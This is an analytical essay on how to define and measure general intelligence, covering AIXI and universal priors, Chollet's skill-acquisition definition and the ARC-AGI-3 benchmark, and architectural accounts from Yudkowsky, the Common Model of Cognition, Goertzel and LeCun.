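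An agent that acts may never get the data that would correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) demonstrates this with AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale. For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing", there is a possible environment that looks normal while AIXI obeys the rule but gives no further reward once AIXI breaks it.

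A suitably chosen language can describe this trap so briefly that AIXI assigns it ten times the probability of all the normal environments together. As long as AIXI does nothing, the trap and the normal environments produce the same observations, so the ten-to-one odds don't change. If it acts, it has only one chance in eleven of receiving any reward, so its expected reward is at most about 0.09. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as the expected reward for doing nothing is higher than that.

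If one language defines AIXI and another defines the scale, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any rule that a program can follow, including "do nothing", some language defines a scale on which an agent following that rule scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter also consider a standard without weights, by which an agent passes if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every agent passes, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's.

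Leike and Hutter agree that such a perverse language is unnatural, but nobody knows how to define a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive weights for languages from how short a program each needs to simulate the others, but the weights he sought don't exist. Requiring a language to have a short interpreter for some ordinary language doesn't help much. The perverse language in the example above needs only four extra bits to run the ordinary one, and somebody would still have to pick the ordinary language.

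Choosing a language therefore has much the same effect as choosing a list of domains, but less visibly. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but they regard it as a relative theory, one that depends on the choice of language. Researchers who fix a language in advance get a definite ranking, but they have to defend that language as they would a list of domains.

### Can software be intelligent by itself?

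Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, draws a much broader conclusion from this result in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). He argues that no software has a measurable intelligence independent of whatever runs it.

René Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact. Bennett thinks AI researchers repeat this mistake when they treat software as a mind and hardware as its body, and he calls it "computational dualism". If f₁ is a program, f₂ the machine that interprets it and f₃ the surrounding world, then the outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)). The outcome depends on what the machine does with the program, so the program alone has no performance to measure. Bennett calls the performance of a software agent "subjective" for this reason in another paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024).

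Bennett proposes to describe the mind as part of the world instead. A task consists of some situations and the outcomes that count as correct in them, and a learner looks for a rule that produces those outcomes. When several rules fit the examples, AIXI favours the one with the shortest description, while Bennett favours the one that rules out the fewest further possibilities. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) compares this less restrictive rule to a hammer, which can also serve as a weapon or a paperweight, whereas a more specific tool has fewer uses. He reports that in earlier experiments a learner that preferred such rules did 110% to 500% better than one that preferred short descriptions.

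The best possible learner would also need a body that lets it form the best possible rules. No finite machine can reach that limit, so Bennett infers that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have assumed.

Bennett is right that performance is a property of a whole system. A chess program on a slow computer loses timed games that it would win on a fast one. But Legg and Hutter can accommodate this by treating the program and the computer together as the agent. Leike and Hutter's result about AIXI also supports a weaker conclusion than Bennett draws. The language in their proof determines the prior probabilities AIXI assigns to environments, or the weights the measure gives them, and neither is hardware. Two computers running the same approximation of AIXI with the same prior would produce the same actions.

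In the 2024 paper, Bennett writes that "Intelligence is primarily a matter of hardware, not software." Yet training can turn a useless neural network into an expert one on the same chips. He could answer that the trained weights are a state of the hardware, as he thinks all software is, but then his sentence no longer contrasts two different things. His more defensible claim is that hardware sets an upper limit on how well any program can learn.

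Bennett's own measure isn't neutral either. He treats all tasks as equally likely, arguing that nothing in the environment favours one goal over another. But the number of tasks of each kind depends on which states of the world the description distinguishes, just as the number of maps of the village depends on whether one divides the ground into three sites or thirty.

### LeCun and Hassabis on specialisation

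The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 was partly about which problems should count. LeCun claimed that people seem general only to themselves. Hassabis disagreed, writing on X that brains are "extremely general". He counted a system as general if it could in principle learn anything computable, a criterion that large trained models could also meet.

In a February 2026 reply, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues doubt that the brain is equivalent to an all-purpose computer. Even if it is, they argue, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems.

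This is correct as a count of possible problems, but it is weak evidence of how specialised people are. Nearly all possible problems resemble the patternless lists of answers described above, which no system could learn from a sample and nobody needs to learn. The paper has better evidence in problems such as chess, which have a pattern but which people still handle badly. Walking feels easy to people because their ancestors' survival depended on it, yet it is hard for machines. Chess, which their ancestors did not need to survive, feels hard to people and is easy for machines.

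These examples are good evidence that evolution shaped what comes easily to people, but weaker evidence that people can learn only what evolution prepared them for, since people also learned to write the chess programs.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They want a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they think existing ones fail at least one of these tests. For example, they reject OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks.

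They expect specialists to win because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, though they present it as a restatement, and it assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But learning to read takes effort once and then helps with law, cookery and chemistry. They acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and do harm when they conflict.

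A system that is already specialised also differs from one that can learn a specialty. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is already specialised, and Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that no AI that also folds laundry will match it at that task. But a system that could learn either job to a superhuman standard, as their definition requires, would be more general than any person. Much of their disagreement with Hassabis is therefore about the word "general", but they do improve on his criterion by taking speed into account.

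Speed still has to be averaged over some set of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, calling this largely separate from their argument, but the question is central to a measure. One system might learn board games in minutes and languages in years, and another the reverse. Which adapts faster overall depends on how much weight the measure gives to each domain.

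### Chollet's fixed scope

The AI researcher François Chollet made this choice explicit in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He first fixes a scope of tasks and then measures how efficiently a system acquires skill within it. His definition has four main parts:

- *Scope*: the tasks that count.
- *Priors*: what the system has built in that helps with a task before it starts.
- *Experience*: how much information it receives while learning.
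- *Generalisation difficulty*: how far the situations in the test differ from those it has practised.

A system scores higher for reaching a given level of skill when generalisation is difficult, and lower when it had more priors and experience to draw on. Its intelligence is its average score over the tasks in the scope, which may have different weights.

Suppose two students reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after a hundred. The first seems to learn more efficiently. But if she grew up playing a nearly identical game, some of her speed comes from what she already knew, and if the test uses only hands that both have practised, neither has shown much ability to handle new ones. Deep Blue would do badly on a measure of learning efficiency that took these factors into account, despite its skill at chess, because its engineers supplied most of that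 skill in advance.

Chollet accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, although they say their own definition is closest to his. They also object to his use of human performance as the standard, because systems that improve by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them.

Some researchers say animals learn quickly because they have a strong built-in bias towards the right solutions. Bennett objects that this merely replaces the question of what intelligence is with the question of what the bias is. His objection is fair if the aim is to explain how animals learn, but anyone comparing two learners still needs to know how strong a bias each started with.

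This is hard to measure directly. Chollet's formal definition expresses priors and difficulty in terms of program lengths, so, like universal intelligence, it cannot be calculated exactly, and it also depends on the choice of programming language. A practical test has to control priors and experience by design.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet published such a test along with the definition. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on this test and 90.4% on a harder second version.

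By then the designers were no longer confident that the puzzles required much generalisation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suggests that AI models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours in its reasoning, although it had received the grids as numbers and the prompt did not include a key matching numbers to colours.

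The Foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. Quick reflexes don't help because the game waits for each move. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

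To keep priors roughly equal, the designers rely on knowledge they expect everyone to have: objects persist and collide, shapes can rotate or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also want each game to be new. They regard two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

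For the human baseline, the Foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each candidate game once. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and a typical participant need not have solved them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among players who finished it, so it excludes people who gave up.

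A model's score on a level compares the baseline number of moves, h, with the model's own number, a:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Because the ratio of baseline moves to model moves is squared, a model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit for a level. The levels of a five-level game have weights from 1 to 5, so later levels count more. A model can get slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

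When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newer model scored 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's methods of managing the model's memory, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the 62.7% is comparable with Sol's 7.8%.

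### What the scores leave out

The Foundation chose to count only moves as a resource. Moves are a reasonable measure of experience within a game, and counting them penalises blind trial and error. However, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) observes, a model can use any amount of computation between moves without losing credit.

This choice affects who ranks higher. With OpenAI's memory software and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in number of moves. But that run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of its 55 games, while the Foundation paid its human participants about $13 per attempted game, before small bonuses. Astra therefore used fewer moves than the typical successful player but cost about 25 times as much.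 As with programming languages, the scores give no basis for choosing one measure over the other.

The test may also measure something narrower than its designers intended. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. If so, models lose marks partly because they have trouble turning a grid of numbers into the picture a person sees at once. The Foundation disagrees, because models can solve some of the games from the same input once people give them a suitable strategy.

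ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A supporter of Chollet's definition can accept this, since the definition only gives a score for a stated scope.

Training is a more serious problem for the test. Chollet's definition accounts for all of a system's priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made during the game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though The Decoder notes that there is no proof it trained on the actual ones.

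The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Nobody can tell how much of a model's score reflects efficient learning without knowing what the model has practised.

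## What does it mean to define general intelligence as an architecture?

A high test score may come from efficient learning or from long practice on similar problems, and looking inside the system is one way to tell which. The architecture account makes the system's inner organisation part of the definition of general intelligence. In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky worked out one version in detail and called it "deliberative general intelligence". He thought that deliberation, the stream of inner speech and imagery that people notice when they think about a problem, accounts for most of intelligence.

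### What follows from the heart comparison

A mind can keep working without some parts of the brain, whereas a body cannot keep working without its heart. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus, which helps to store new memories, from both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test. He could pick up some new manual skills, but he could no longer have learned law or French. So losing a subsystem can leave familiar skills intact while destroying much of a person's ability to learn new domains.

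Interdependence is also not enough for intelligence, since the parts of a car engine depend on one another. Yudkowsky says people are intelligent because they have the right subsystems doing the right things, so he has to specify which subsystems these are and what they do.

### Five levels and a triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky introduces the theory by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb immediately, without reasoning about it. He pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges in less than a second. He offers this only as an illustration, because people can't observe most of what happens in their minds. The theory divides the mind's work among five levels, each built on the one below.

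The lowest is the *code level*, which in a brain consists of neurons. He puts their top speed at about 200 signals a second, so anything a person does in under a second takes fewer than 200 steps in sequence. The brain therefore has to do much of its work in parallel. It might compare what a person sees with all her stored memories at once. A computer can perform far more steps in sequence in the same time and could search its memories by a different method, so an AI need not copy this level.

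*Sensory modalities*, such as sight and hearing, come next. Layers of feature detectors in the visual system pick out edges, then surfaces, then whole objects. Yudkowsky proposes that imagination runs the same layers in reverse, from the idea of a pyramid down to its edges and shading. A modality also keeps unchanged things looking the same, so a tipped chess pawn still looks like the same pawn.

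Colour vision is his best example. The colours of natural surfaces vary along roughly five to seven dimensions, and natural light varies along three. The human eye's three colour channels are too few to distinguish every surface, but they are enough to correct for changes in the light, so a lemon looks yellow both at noon and at sunset.

The third level consists of *concepts*, which people learn from experience and store. People use concepts to recognise things, such as the light bulb in a lamp, and to change mental images. Someone who imagines a red lemon changes the lemon's colour but keeps its usual shape and texture. To combine "triangular" with "light bulb", the mind has to select the triangle's shape and ignore its colour and the thickness of its lines. A triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so the mind resolves the conflict by moving to a neighbouring concept, the pyramid. It then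 rounds the pyramid's edges, because the bulb concept includes the knowledge that bulbs are made of glass, and sharp glass cuts people.

A *thought* is a temporary structure of concepts. Here it applies "triangular" to "light bulb", which differs from imagining a triangle that resembles a bulb. The concepts remain in storage afterwards, while the thought may never occur again. In Yudkowsky's summary, "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented."

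*Deliberation* is a sequence of thoughts that serves a goal. The light bulb takes only one thought, but manufacturing it would take more. Yudkowsky gives the example of designing a bicycle, where the designer moves from good transport to fast propulsion, then to pushing on the ground, to a wheel, and finally to spokes and tyres. He insists that deliberation should not follow a rigid procedure. If the designer can't work out why a wheel wobbles, she can note the puzzle, move on to the brakes, and return to the wobble when something reminds her of it.

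### A table of sums

Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to build a high-level process without the levels beneath it. He imagined researchers who did not know how a computer adds and tried to build a machine that does arithmetic by storing facts, such as that two and two make four. A table of sums for every pair of 32-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion. A processor needs only a rule for adding two binary digits and a carry, which it applies 32 times.

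The researchers would run into a "common-sense problem" for addition, because their machine would always lack some obvious fact. They might recruit volunteers to type in more sums or blame the problem on slow computers.

His real target was the semantic network, a web of named concepts in which "hamburger" might have a link to "food". If someone replaced all the names with random codes, no one could tell from the web which code had meant hamburger and which had meant chair. Such systems also need endless rules that people never have to memorise, such as the rule that if Ann passes Beth on a straight road, Ann is then nearer the end. A person can see this by picturing the road.

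Yudkowsky concedes that the analogy doesn't prove that this mistake caused AI's failures, and that a table of sums has an advantage over a semantic network because anyone who studied the table could work out the rule behind it.

That second concession has turned out to be important. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small neural network on sums that wrap round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. They showed it 30% of the possible sums. It memorised those first, but with more training it learned to answer the rest. They found that it was treating numbers as rotations around a circle and adding the angles, a procedure nobody had programmed. The argument from the table therefore supports the claim that a competent system needs a level beneath its facts, but it doesn't show that a designer has to build that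 level by hand.

### Physics envy

Yudkowsky also criticises what he calls "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain intelligence in the way that a few equations explain many physical events. He thinks AI researchers have the opposite problem from physicists. Physicists look for an unknown bottom layer, while AI researchers already know theirs, ones and zeros, and have to arrange it into something useful. Similarly, knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms isn't enough to build one.

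Yudkowsky blamed physics envy for a wasteful style of research in which each project tested one supposed key to intelligence and then discarded it. His example was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought its methods were worth reusing even though the program was not a complete mind, but other researchers mostly ignored them. He also distinguished a generic method from a general mind. A neural network can train on almost any problem where small improvements lead towards a solution, but he regarded it as a tool that a mind might use.

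Later developments fit this argument poorly. Developers produced language models largely by training one kind of network to predict text, which looks like the sort of simple idea Yudkowsky warned against. Language also came earlier than he expected. He had recommended starting with senses for small virtual worlds, such as one of billiard balls or a 100-by-100 Go board, and thought conversation with humans might come much later, perhaps as an ordinary skill.

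A defender can answer that a simple training rule can produce a complex mind, just as natural selection, which is simple to state, produced the eye. Whether trained networks contain one compact mechanism or many specialised ones is a separate dispute. But the success of language models counts against his practical advice, because researchers made substantial progress without first deciding which subsystems a mind needs.

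### Other lists of essential parts

If general intelligence is a particular architecture, people who study architectures should be able to agree on its parts. The most deliberate attempt to agree is the Common Model of Cognition, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed in 2017 as the "standard model of the mind". Brain Inspired, a podcast on neuroscience and AI, describes it as a way to find consensus on the minimal components of a human-like mind, rather than as an architecture itself.

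The Common Model has a working memory, two long-term memories (one for facts and one for procedures), perception and motor control. Suppose someone asks a child what 7 and 5 make. Perception puts the question into her working memory, which triggers a stored procedure that retrieves the answer from her memory for facts. The number 12 arrives in working memory and triggers another procedure, for saying it. Each cycle selects a single action and takes about 50 milliseconds in people, so complicated behaviour requires many cycles. The child has memorised this sum, as Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers would recommend, but for 4,718 plus 2,956 she needs a procedure for calculating the answer.

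Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book that contains Yudkowsky's paper, emphasises how the parts help one another. In his theory of cognitive synergy, a mind has several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. When one process gets stuck, the problem passes to another. For example, a robot trying to get a ball out from under a sofa may find too many possible chains of reasoning to follow. It could draw on its memory of past events to come up with the idea of using a stick, then run a simulation to check whether the stick is long enough.

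Goertzel also suggests that a system with nearly all the right parts may perform far worse than a complete one. This makes an architecture hard to test before it is finished, because if a half-built system performs badly, its designers can say that the remaining parts will fix it.

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an architecture centred on predicting the results of actions. Suppose a robot has to move a cup away from the edge of a table. Its *actor* module proposes a series of movements, its *world model* predicts where the cup will end up, and its *cost* module scores the result, with a high cost for a broken cup. The actor then adjusts the movements until the predicted cost is low. One part of the cost module is fixed and acts like pain or hunger, while another learns to predict future costs. Because this architecture is built to optimise, it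 is compatible with either account of general intelligence.

| Proposal | Parts it treats as essential | How they work together |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's five levels | Neurons or code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts, deliberation | Each level builds on the one below, and thoughts alter mental images |
| Common Model of Cognition | Perception, motor control, working memory, memory for facts, memory for procedures | Procedures respond to working memory and select one action per cycle |
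| Goertzel's cognitive synergy | Several kinds of memory, each with its own learning process, and a shared store of knowledge | A process that gets stuck receives help from the others |
| LeCun's 2022 design | Perception, world model, cost, actor, short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the others for each task | The actor searches for actions with a low predicted cost |

All four include perception, some form of memory and a way of choosing what to do, but they differ on much of the rest. Yudkowsky considers mental imagery indispensable, and LeCun's world model has a similar role, but Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom left imagery out of their model because researchers had not agreed on it. *2017 Symposium*, the web page for a meeting about their model, warns against assuming that the missing parts are unimportant. Leaving out unsettled parts is sensible for a shared model, but it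 makes the model a weak basis for a definition, since its contents depend on what researchers have agreed on so far.

Critics at the time doubted that the field had settled much. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) objects to the comparison with the standard model of particle physics because physicists have laws of symmetry that make their model predictive, whereas researchers on the mind may not agree on which elements to list or how finely to divide them. It also warns that settling on a model too early could push promising approaches aside. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord argue that the model has a glaring omission and question the standard of evidence for saying that different architectures have converged.

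The convergence is weaker evidence than it would be if the architectures had been developed independently, because they have overlapping authors and a shared tradition. The proposal relied mainly on three architectures, ACT-R, Soar and Sigma. Rosenbloom helped to develop Soar and went on to develop Sigma, and Interalia Magazine's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* notes that Lebiere has worked on ACT-R since 1991.

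### From diagrams to working systems

Researchers are still working on the Common Model, mostly by extending it. In 2025 Laird and his colleagues proposed adding metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Their proposal needs no new module, because working memory can hold descriptions of the mind's own processes, and the existing procedures can reason about them. Goertzel's group has been rebuilding its older OpenCog software as Hyperon. Hyperon has not yet demonstrated the jump in ability that his theory predicts for a complete system.

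LeCun's design has produced more striking results, though only for some of its parts. In 2025 researchers at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, they used it to control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The system predicted the results of different movements and chose those that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. The arms picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. The experiment tested perception, prediction and planning. Movements were scored only by how close they would bring the scene to the goal picture, so the built-in drives and most of the other modules were left out. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models.

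Other researchers have put language models inside architectures of the older kind. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, sets out a general plan for doing this. A language model does the reasoning, and the surrounding software provides a working memory, long-term memories for events, facts and skills, and a repeated cycle of proposing, evaluating and choosing actions. In 2025, Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird checked which patterns from older architectures are missing from systems built on language models.

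Researchers can test the heart comparison directly on such systems by removing a part and seeing what happens. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters controlled by a language model. Each character had a record of its experiences, a process for drawing conclusions from that record and a process for making plans. When the researchers removed these parts, human judges found the characters' answers less believable, but the characters still functioned.

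Voyager, a system that used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, depended more heavily on its parts. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues found that it discovered 93% fewer kinds of item when they replaced the part that chose its next task with random choices, and 73% fewer when they removed the part that checked its work.

The software around a model still makes a large difference to performance in 2026, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Supporters of the architectural definition can fairly cite this as evidence that organisation matters. It is weaker evidence for any particular organisation, because most of the performance in all these systems comes from the model, whose internal organisation came from training.

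### Meaning, necessity or human accident

The claim that general intelligence is an architecture may be about what the word "intelligence" means, what any intelligent system needs, or how human minds happen to work.

The architectural definition fails as a claim about meaning, and its own analogy with the heart shows why. In 1982 surgeons gave Barney Clark a mechanical heart made of plastic and metal. People called it a heart because it pumped his blood. Similarly, most people would call a machine with an unfamiliar organisation intelligent if it learned plumbing, French and contract law as quickly as a person does, even before they knew how it worked.

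A philosopher might reply that "intelligence" may refer to whatever organisation underlies the standard examples, just as "gold" refers to a particular element. Fool's gold looks like gold but isn't gold, because it isn't that element. But the standard examples of intelligence may not share an organisation in the way that samples of gold share an element. Many people call octopuses intelligent, and octopuses, unlike humans, have most of their neurons in their arms. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the human design is part of the meaning either. He writes that our species has "one particular kind of general intelligence".

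The claim that this architecture is necessary depends on limited resources. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has no separate senses, concepts or trains of thought, but no computer can run it. A system with limited time has to ignore most possibilities. A Go board of 100 by 100 points has about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ arrangements of black, white and empty points, so a learner that treated each as unrelated to the others would almost never see the same one twice. A learner therefore has to notice features that arrangements share, such as lines and groups. Yudkowsky argues on these grounds that a system could not learn concepts without layers of features, or find useful thoughts without concepts.

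This makes it plausible that every efficient general intelligence has some kind of layered organisation, but it doesn't show that there must be five levels or that the senses must come first. What counts as general intelligence also depends on how much detail the architecture specifies. Requiring only perception, memory and action would include a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a living room, while requiring a 50-millisecond cycle would exclude a faster copy of a human mind. A useful definition needs a level of detail between these. Yudkowsky tries to find one by allowing an AI to have different senses and no inner speech, provided that something else performs the same functions.

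Even a claim at that level is hard to test, as mental imagery shows. Some people, including Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull, report that they cannot form visual images, a condition called aphantasia. This is evidence that a person can do creative and technical work without conscious pictures. But the visual system may still do similar work unconsciously, in which case aphantasia would not refute Yudkowsky's theory.

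Earlier language models may be another counterexample, since they became competent in many domains from text alone. A supporter of the architecture account can deny that these models were generally intelligent, and may be right. But the argument is circular if the only reason for denying it is that the models lacked the required architecture. The supporter needs to show that the models failed at something because a particular part of that architecture was missing.

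The claim about people is the easiest to defend and has some evidence behind it. Experiments cited by Yudkowsky found that imagining a picture can leave a faint afterimage, as seeing one does, and that imagery activates the primary visual cortex. In cats, about ten times as many nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the preceding relay station as run forwards. One would expect this if the brain uses its visual system in reverse to create images, though Yudkowsky acknowledges that neuroscientists had several other explanations for the fibres. Further research could prove him wrong about this without showing that people lack general intelligence, so his theory is an explanation of human intelligence and not a definition of intelligence.

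### Does a definition need a mechanism?

This leads to two common objections to architectural definitions, that they presuppose a theory that may be false and that they generalise from one species. Yudkowsky partly anticipated the second, writing that "Humans are not good examples of minds-in-general". He expected an AI to begin as a primitive general intelligence, whereas human ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general ones. But his confidence that an AI would need the same five levels came from a single example, humans, and from the failure of earlier AI programs that lacked those levels. He admitted that this failure alone proves little, because the programs also lacked human features with no obvious bearing on intelligence, such as two legs.

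The best reply is that a definition based on results is of little use to an engineer. Knowing that a general intelligence should optimise efficiently across domains doesn't help someone design one, just as knowing that a plane should stay in the air doesn't help them design a wing. Results can also mislead people trying to recognise general intelligence, because developers can train a system on problems that resemble the test. If researchers knew which mechanism produced general learning, they could check directly whether a system had it.

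That is a good reason to look for the mechanism, but researchers still need results to judge whether they have found it. Even Yudkowsky's architectural paper relies on them. He notes that programmers can easily persuade themselves that the symbols in their program correspond to the world, so he ranks a system's grasp of reality by increasingly demanding tests, which include predicting what will happen, choosing the best of several actions and inventing new actions to reach a goal. He prefers usefulness as a test of truth because "it is harder to cheat".

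An architectural definition of general intelligence could eventually become reasonable in the way that the modern definition of tuberculosis did. Doctors once identified the disease, then called consumption, by symptoms such as coughing and weight loss. In 1882 Robert Koch found the bacterium that causes it, and doctors now define the disease by that bacterium, so a patient can have a similar cough without having tuberculosis. Doctors could make this change because they had first used the symptoms to find patients, and the same bacterium kept turning up in them. Researchers on intelligence have no comparable finding yet. Their several lists of parts overlap only in broad terms, and nobody has shown that any of the lists fits every system that learns across many domains.

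## How do the parts of a mind produce abilities and competence in a domain?

Even if researchers agreed on a list of a mind's parts, they would still have to explain how those parts make someone good at chess or plumbing. Yudkowsky argues in his 2002 paper that each subsystem of the human mind contributes to several cognitive abilities, which he calls "talents", and that each ability depends on several subsystems. Each ability in turn helps in many domains, and each domain calls for many abilities as well as acquired expertise. On this view, human minds mostly don't have a separate part for each domain. Expertise can also carry over between domains, since knowing how to work with fractions helps both a carpenter and a cook.

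Here is a simplified mind with three subsystems, three abilities and three domains:

| Ability | Subsystems it uses | Domains it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Planning several steps ahead | Mental imagery, memory for events | Chess, plumbing |
| Picturing what someone describes | Mental imagery, language | Plumbing, French |
| Recalling what someone said | Memory for events, language | Chess, French |

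A real mind has far more parts, abilities and domains, but even this simple one could mislead an observer. Suppose an injury destroys someone's mental imagery, so that she can no longer plan ahead or picture what people describe. Plumbing uses both abilities, while chess and French use one each, so her plumbing suffers most. Similarly, losing memory for events would harm chess most, and losing language would harm French most. An observer who tested only the three domains might wrongly conclude that the mind has one part for plumbing, one for chess and one for French.

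Yudkowsky allows that some subsystems may serve mainly one ability or one domain, but he claims that this is not the general pattern.

### Why people asked "intelligent in what domain?"

AI researchers once built many programs that had roughly one part per domain. Expert systems, for example, stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify likely infections and recommend antibiotics. To cover tax law as well, programmers would have had to interview tax lawyers and write a new set of rules.

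Yudkowsky believes that this way of working led people to expect a separate subsystem for each competency. He thinks this is why people who wanted to build an intelligent AI were asked, "AI that is intelligent in what domain?" The question makes sense for an expert system, which can do nothing without its rules, but it would be odd to ask about a child, who might become a plumber or a lawyer and would use many of the same abilities in either job.

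This explanation is a guess about history, and expert systems were only partly one-to-one. MYCIN's developers found that they could remove the medical rules and reuse the rest of the program, which linked rules together, with rules about other subjects. The general part was of little use by itself because it could not learn the rules it needed.

Yudkowsky also suspects that specialised AI cannot reach humanlike performance even in most single domains. He makes an exception for perception, because sensory systems depend less on the rest of the mind. He makes another for problems that people have no suitable sense for and so solve by slow reasoning, and he puts Deep Blue's chess in this category. AlphaFold might fit there too. But this second exception could cover almost any success by a specialised AI, since someone can always say afterwards that people lacked the right sense for the problem.

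Some competencies matter more than others because they help a mind acquire the rest. Yudkowsky borrows the image of an "ability surface" from the AI developer Peter Voss. The height of the surface at each point represents how capable a mind is in one domain. Getting better at chess raises one point, while getting better at learning tends to raise the whole surface.

### Memory times imagery

Abilities depend on several parts of a mind at once, so it is easy to give one part too much credit. Yudkowsky warns that improving a subsystem may raise an ability that the subsystem cannot produce alone. Suppose a person's planning ability equals her memory multiplied by her imagery. If both are 2, her planning ability is 4, and if practice raises her memory to 3, her planning ability rises to 6. But if her imagery were 0, her planning ability would be 0 however good her memory was.

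If the two parts added instead of multiplying, the same practice would raise her planning ability from 4 to 5, and a memory of 3 with no imagery would still give her an ability of 3. Someone who knows only that better memory improves planning can't tell whether the parts multiply or add, and would have to vary the imagery too. With imagery at 4, an extra unit of memory adds 4 to her ability if the parts multiply, but still only 1 if they add.

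Differences between people can mislead in the same way. If everyone in a population has an imagery level of 2 and memory varies from 1 to 3, planning ability varies from 2 to 6. Differences in memory account for all of this variation, even though nobody in the population could plan without imagery.

### Modules and general mechanisms

Evolutionary psychologists disagree about whether the mind's parts are specialised for particular problems. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that most of the mind consists of *modules*, which evolved by natural selection to solve problems that human ancestors met repeatedly, such as choosing a mate or spotting people who cheat in an exchange. A module works quickly and automatically, and it may not use information held elsewhere in the mind. For example, two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

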